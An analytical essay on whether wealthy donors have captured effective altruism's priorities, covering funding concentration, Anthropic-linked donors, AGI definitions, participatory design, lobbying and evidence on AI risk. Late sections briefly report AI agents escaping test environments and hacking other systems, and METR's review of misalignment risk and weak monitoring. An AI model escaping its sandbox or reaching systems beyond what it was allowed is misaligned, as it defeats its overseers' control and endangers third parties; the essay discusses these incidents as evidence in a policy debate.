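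If arguments set effective altruism's priorities, effective altruists whose income doesn't depend on the movement should rank causes much as its employees do, and the priorities should survive the loss of a donor. Different rankings, and research that follows whichever donor is paying, would point to money instead. Knowing what the donors cared about before they met any effective altruists would also help to separate the two explanations.

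Moore's figures allow a rough version of the first comparison. Open Philanthropy's successor put about half of its 2025 money into catastrophic risks. The other organisations Moore counted together put about 10 percent into catastrophic risks and about 70 percent into global health. Even without GiveWell, which funds only global health, the others put only about 20 percent into catastrophic risks. The biggest funder therefore has different priorities from the movement's other donors. Capture would produce this difference, but so could a division of labour, since few evaluators advise the public on AI charities and small donors may reasonably leave that field to specialists. Some of the other donors are also very rich.

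There is also some evidence of pressure. In December 2021 Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, then a prominent critic within the field, published a paper arguing that research on existential risk was too narrow and undemocratic. Kinstler reports that people advised them not to publish and warned that they and their institutions might lose funding. The paper went through 28 revisions. Kinstler doesn't describe any actual loss of funding, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was funding Cremer's doctorate. But people may keep quiet simply because they expect to lose funding.

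On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, readers of the Guardian article divided over the same issue. One accepted much of it, especially the danger of capture, and thought a movement that owes its existence to one billionaire will struggle to keep its moral independence even if he never makes a demand. Another, a left-wing reader, thought Moskovitz's money had not in practice been diverted from the best uses, but made an exception for most of Bankman-Fried's political spending, which included about $10 million for Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost a congressional primary in Oregon. This reader wanted billionaires to hand their money to Open Philanthropy and stay out of the details. Someone replied that this would only move control from one billionaire to a very small board.

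### Whose money it is

Cremer proposed a list of reforms to MacAskill, including better protection for whistleblowers and more openness about funding and conference invitations. MacAskill said he wanted to support more "critical work", and the movement later held a contest for criticism. Cremer came away thinking he considered the existing way of raising and distributing money rigorous enough. MacAskill disputes this and told Kinstler he favoured "increasing donor diversity". The contest resembles what Táíwò calls deference, since it gave critics attention but left the decisions with the same people.

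In January 2023 an anonymous group of effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a post on the EA Forum. They proposed that the movement make its funding decisions collectively within five years, after trials with small sums, and award some grants by lottery among applications that pass a basic check. They also wanted donors to put much of their wealth into trusts controlled by the movement's institutions.

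Nick Whitaker replied that month in a post titled *The EA community does not own its donors' money*. He argued that Moskovitz and Tuna can give their fortune to whomever they like, and that they could take it elsewhere if members tried to vote on it. He also thought it unclear who would count as a member.

Whitaker is right that donors own the money, and that defeats any claim that members are entitled to a vote. But it is a poor answer to the charge of capture, because Táíwò and Stein start from the fact that donors own the money and can withdraw it, and they would see that as the problem.

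Donors can't capture money that was already theirs, which narrows the charge of elite capture. But members contribute their careers, research and reputations to the movement. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had given more than $10 million to 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, which had moved health care in poor countries down its list of priorities and was urging students towards AI. If donors caused that change, they controlled more than their own money, but the arguments for AI work may instead have convinced the staff.

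Giving members the vote would also leave Táíwò's filter in place. In a 2020 survey, 71 percent of effective altruists were male and 76 percent were white, and most lived in the United States or Britain. Power would pass from a few billionaires to a larger group of mostly well-educated people, and families who need bednets would still have no say. Táíwò and Stein point instead to participatory funding, but most of the people longtermist projects are meant to help don't exist yet. MacAskill has suggested permanent citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, but living people would still have to choose the members, who could only guess what future people would want.

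Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, makes a deeper objection in *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021). She argues that the movement's method favours single interventions with measurable effects and so undervalues political struggles to change institutions. Táíwò and Stein treat the metrics as a good idea that failed to restrain rich donors. On Crary's view, the metrics would mislead even if poor people chose the grants. Open Philanthropy's record offers her some support. Karnofsky and Berger decided against doing more on American immigration policy partly because they had never had a clear theory of how to change the politics around it. A funder who needs such a theory in advance will seldom pay for the early years of a political movement. But Open Philanthropy did give $50 million to set up its criminal justice programme as an independent organisation, so the method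 doesn't exclude politics altogether.

### New money from AI companies

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to attract more donors. It reports directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The movement's money is still highly concentrated. By Moore's count, effective giving organisations directed roughly $2 billion in 2025. Coefficient moved about $1 billion of that, and Coefficient and GiveWell together moved at least three-quarters. These shares depend on who counts as an effective altruist funder. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) pointed out that many other grantmakers support the same charities and might provide most of the money.

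AI safety is a clearer case. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) spent $63.6 million on it in 2024, nearly five times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder. In October 2025 the foundation conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of this funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder). New donors can only correct those blind spots if they make up their own minds, but Coefficient also offers to advise them.

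The largest group of new donors works at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). That is 28 times the $4 billion that Coefficient had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away by late 2025. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Little of this money has arrived. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026).

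Several of the new donors held effective altruism's ideas before they had much money. This is good evidence that the ideas persuaded them, and it doesn't fit the story of a movement that courts rich outsiders. Moore writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still a student when he pledged to give away a tenth of his income. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with Dario. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism.

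Anthropic's donors can be sincere and still have a conflict of interest, because their fortunes depend on the company's value and some of the groups they are likely to fund assess its safety. Transformer quotes Karnofsky's own observation that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible external reviewers. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. An applicant's complaint alone is weak evidence, since funders reject applicants for many reasons. The evidence would be stronger if, over several years, Anthropic's donors funded groups whose work helps the company and passed over equally capable groups that want it to slow down.

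Some grantees have taken precautions. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, takes money from the large AI companies. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety have published no policy on donations from the companies' employees. Refusing money is easier for a group with other funders, and AI safety has few funders.

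## Who sets the priorities for AI

Táíwò wrote about technology companies before he wrote about effective altruism. In his 2020 essay, he didn't mention AI, but he warned that elites were taking over the means of producing knowledge. He had in mind corporations monopolising local news, the looting of journalism as a profession, corporate and government interference in democratic processes, and the hold of elite interests over university research.

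In their Guardian article, Táíwò and Stein briefly compare AI risk with other dangers. They write that fraud at a crypto company, or billionaires' ulterior motives taking over a movement, is "far more likely than a robot apocalypse". Most people who work on AI risk could accept the comparison, since companies commit fraud every year and extinction can be worth preventing even if it is less likely than that.

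### The geoengineering precedent

Táíwò has dealt more directly with another disputed technology, solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet mainly by reflecting more sunlight into space. Some critics want scientists to abandon research on it because they think it perpetuates colonialism. In *Who Are the Engineers?*, Táíwò and Talati (2022) reply that this argument is itself "performatively colonial" and recommend a more inclusive framework for governing the research.

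Some African scientists who study geoengineering make a similar case. In a statement published by the Degrees Initiative, a charity that supports such research in developing countries, they argue that geoengineering would affect Africa whoever deployed it, and that halting research would stop African scientists from shaping what the world knows about it. The Caravan's *Africa Is Not a Solar Geoengineering Test Site* takes the opposite side, warning of disrupted monsoons and food systems. It also asks who sets the research agenda, even though some large funders have promised to include African scientists.

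On Táíwò's theory, including those scientists would help but wouldn't be enough, because they are an elite relative to the farmers whose rainfall is at stake. Shuchi Talati, who now runs a nonprofit that promotes fair deliberation about geoengineering, applies the same criticism to herself. In *Colonialism, SRM, and Contending with DSG's Privilege*, Sipra and Talati (2026) write that the global North has more of the power to set agendas and hand out resources, and that their own organisation has money, visibility and convening power that many Southern partners struggle to get.

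Táíwò's positions on geoengineering and AI are somewhat inconsistent. He doesn't think an unjust distribution of power is a reason to abandon geoengineering research, but when discussing AI, he and Stein treat donors' excitement about a subject as a reason to doubt that it deserves the money. This may be because the harm from climate change was much better documented in 2022 than any catastrophic harm from AI. But the geoengineering position is easier to defend, and applied to AI it would mean continuing to study the risk while changing who governs the work.

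### Who defines the problem

Several leading AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks, but they don't agree on what would count. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compared the definitions and found that each depends on a judgement about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework rejects purely economic measures but leaves out physical tasks, so a system could reach its top level without being able to help a patient out of bed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this exclusion puzzling, since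 physical tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones.

They think such choices affect which research gets funded. As evidence, they cite a researcher who knew of no grant offer in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI, a subject that is left out when a definition considers only what a system can do. But this is only what one person knew about one year, and funders may have had other reasons for not offering grants.

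Most of the definitions come from people with relatively more power over AI's future, and those more likely to suffer from it have had little part in writing them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that openness alone would fix this. They point to the UN's climate panel, where developed countries supply 89 percent of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Even when the panel explains its choices, lay readers who disagree rarely have the expertise to work out an alternative. The researchers suggest citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, but don't want a referendum on every technical question.

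This is good evidence that an elite controls the definitions, but weaker evidence that it steers them towards its own ends, because the definitions conflict with one another. OpenAI's definition comes closest to being self-serving, since a company that sells software to employers gains if "intelligence" means doing paid work.

Definitions do more immediate damage in systems that governments already use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a Latin American government's model for scoring the risks faced by 3.9 million children. Officials presented the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted entry into a programme that separates children from their families. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that this one had been chosen because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme,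 some because their cases never reach the agency, so the model could not learn what put them at risk.

The model's developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated from their families. The model triggers an alert for the top 5 percent of scores, and that group included 73 percent of the separated children. At those rates, screening all 3.9 million children would produce about 195,000 alerts, of which roughly 8,500 would be correct, and would miss about 3,200 separated children. The auditors delivered these findings in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

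### Who gets consulted

Designers can respond to this problem by inviting affected people to take part. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on projects that did this and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved. They distinguished four levels of participation, from consulting people about their preferences to letting them own the process.

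Most projects gave participants little influence. All 80 asked them about the user interface, but only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing what it should optimise. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys and workshops to find out what people wanted, 57 did so only once.

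None of the projects let participants decide against using AI. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose their sample, since if a community talked researchers out of building a system, there would be no paper about its design. The sampling is less likely to explain the other figures, though their importance depends on the project. Musicians trying out a composing tool may only want a say in how it works, while parents whose families a child welfare agency will score may care most about whether the system is built at all.

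The researchers blamed deadlines, budgets and targets set by management. One admitted often using "participatory" to mean two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. It probably is if the two hours improve the system, but they also let an organisation present a finished plan as something the community helped to make. Neither Delgado and colleagues nor Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Táíwò, so their arguments parallel his theory rather than apply it.

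### Who decides

Governments can overrule companies unless companies have captured them. In *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), Tucker, Ericson and colleagues argue that this has largely happened. In their view, the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles put growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare, partly because of corporate lobbying. They propose an openly anti-capitalist policy that would put technological infrastructure under democratic control.

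Lobbying can work without bribery. Companies hold information that regulators need and can choose how much to share. They can also flood officials with similar submissions. Officials tend to trust people they see as part of their own group, and this is hard to legislate against because nobody has to do anything improper.

But many voters also want growth, so a law that favours it isn't proof of capture. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case where companies obtained a change that most of the public opposed. Their remedy also needs more than public ownership. A state that owned the data centres could leave the decisions to a small group of officials, and Táíwò's filter would apply to them too.

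### Critics have donors too

The critics of AI companies also depend on wealthy foundations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list three recent commitments to AI in the public interest. Current AI, launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025, started with $400 million and hopes to raise that to $2.5 billion within five years. Ten foundations have jointly promised $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has promised 144 organisations a total of $73.5 million. The grants so far have gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, AI literacy and community engagement.

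Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, more than the $63.6 million that Open Philanthropy is estimated to have spent on AI safety in 2024. A pledge isn't the same as money spent, but the comparison shows that fields other than AI safety also have rich patrons. If dependence on donors discredits research on extinction, it also discredits much of the research on bias and surveillance.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't draw that conclusion. They complain that none of the three funders requires an independent evaluation of the AI systems it supports. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such evaluations, so they stand to gain from a requirement. Still, they found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms.

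A partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026 worries them for another reason. It commits $200 million in grants, free use of Anthropic's models and technical help to health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. They expect it to pay for useful services, but also to leave many of those services dependent on one company's model and on tests that company developed.

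### Is AI risk a donors' preoccupation?

The charge of elite capture is largely right about who has paid for AI safety research, but the agenda's origin doesn't determine whether the danger is real.

Better evidence on AI has appeared since Táíwò and Stein wrote. In October 2026 METR, the evaluator that refuses AI companies' money, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models improve. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

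A sceptic could object that METR belongs to the field whose priorities are in dispute, but the companies' own admissions are harder to dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A company might exaggerate its product's power to attract customers, but it has little to gain from admitting that it lost control of the product. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The incidents fall far short of an apocalypse, but they are failures of control in working systems, which critics could still treat as speculation in 2022.

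Concern has also spread well beyond effective altruism's donors. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. By early December, according to Transformer, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, though none has become law.

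Ordinary people are uneasy too, though their worries are less specific. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Someone can give that answer because they worry about jobs or faked videos, without having thought about extinction. Officials may have learned about the risk from donor-funded research, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of the danger, but it does mean that donors no longer control the discussion.

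### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics also argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

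This is strong evidence against a simple version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and one danger uses it up. But reading a headline takes almost no effort, while a regulator that assigns ten inspectors to one problem can't assign them to another. Distraction is therefore more likely to affect budgets than opinions, and the experiments didn't examine budgets.

Governments have set up AI safety institutes to study the most advanced models, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard say none has a mandate to monitor systems already in use. Of the eleven members of the institutes' international network, they count only Kenya and Singapore as part of the global South. To show that extinction risks have distracted governments from auditing, though, they would need evidence that the institutes' money would otherwise have gone to audits. Brazil's national AI plan suggests that audits compete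 mainly with other AI spending. The plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and about $21 million of that, less than half of one percent, goes to oversight and governance of any kind. Auditors would therefore gain very little even if Brazil spent nothing on extinction risks.

### A real danger in few hands

If the danger is real, Táíwò's question about who controls the agenda matters more, because someone must decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. AI companies now make much of that decision. Anthropic wrote the risk report that METR reviewed, and kept some examples out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but the public couldn't see them and so couldn't revise its view in the same way.

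A narrow group can also address a real risk in a way that benefits its own members. Suppose a government requires companies to pay for a $20 million safety assessment before releasing an advanced model. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on the assessment, while a rival with $40 million would spend half. The assessment might prevent a disaster and also protect the largest companies from competition. Those companies could support it for either reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell which one had shaped the details.

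The proposals in Congress would spread this power to different degrees. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would move the decision from executives to officials. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The people harmed could then sue the company without waiting to be consulted. That is closer to what Táíwò means by constructive politics, although a lawsuit would come too late for the worst disasters.

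Unlike the participants in Delgado and colleagues' 80 projects, American voters have been able to reject the data centres that AI runs in. On November 3, 2026, they voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly every one. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

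Local voters have power only within their own town, so a company that loses one vote can build somewhere else, perhaps in a poorer place that needs the tax revenue more. Local votes work reasonably well for noise and water because the people affected live nearby. But an advanced model could harm people anywhere, and they have no comparable vote on whether a company trains or releases it.
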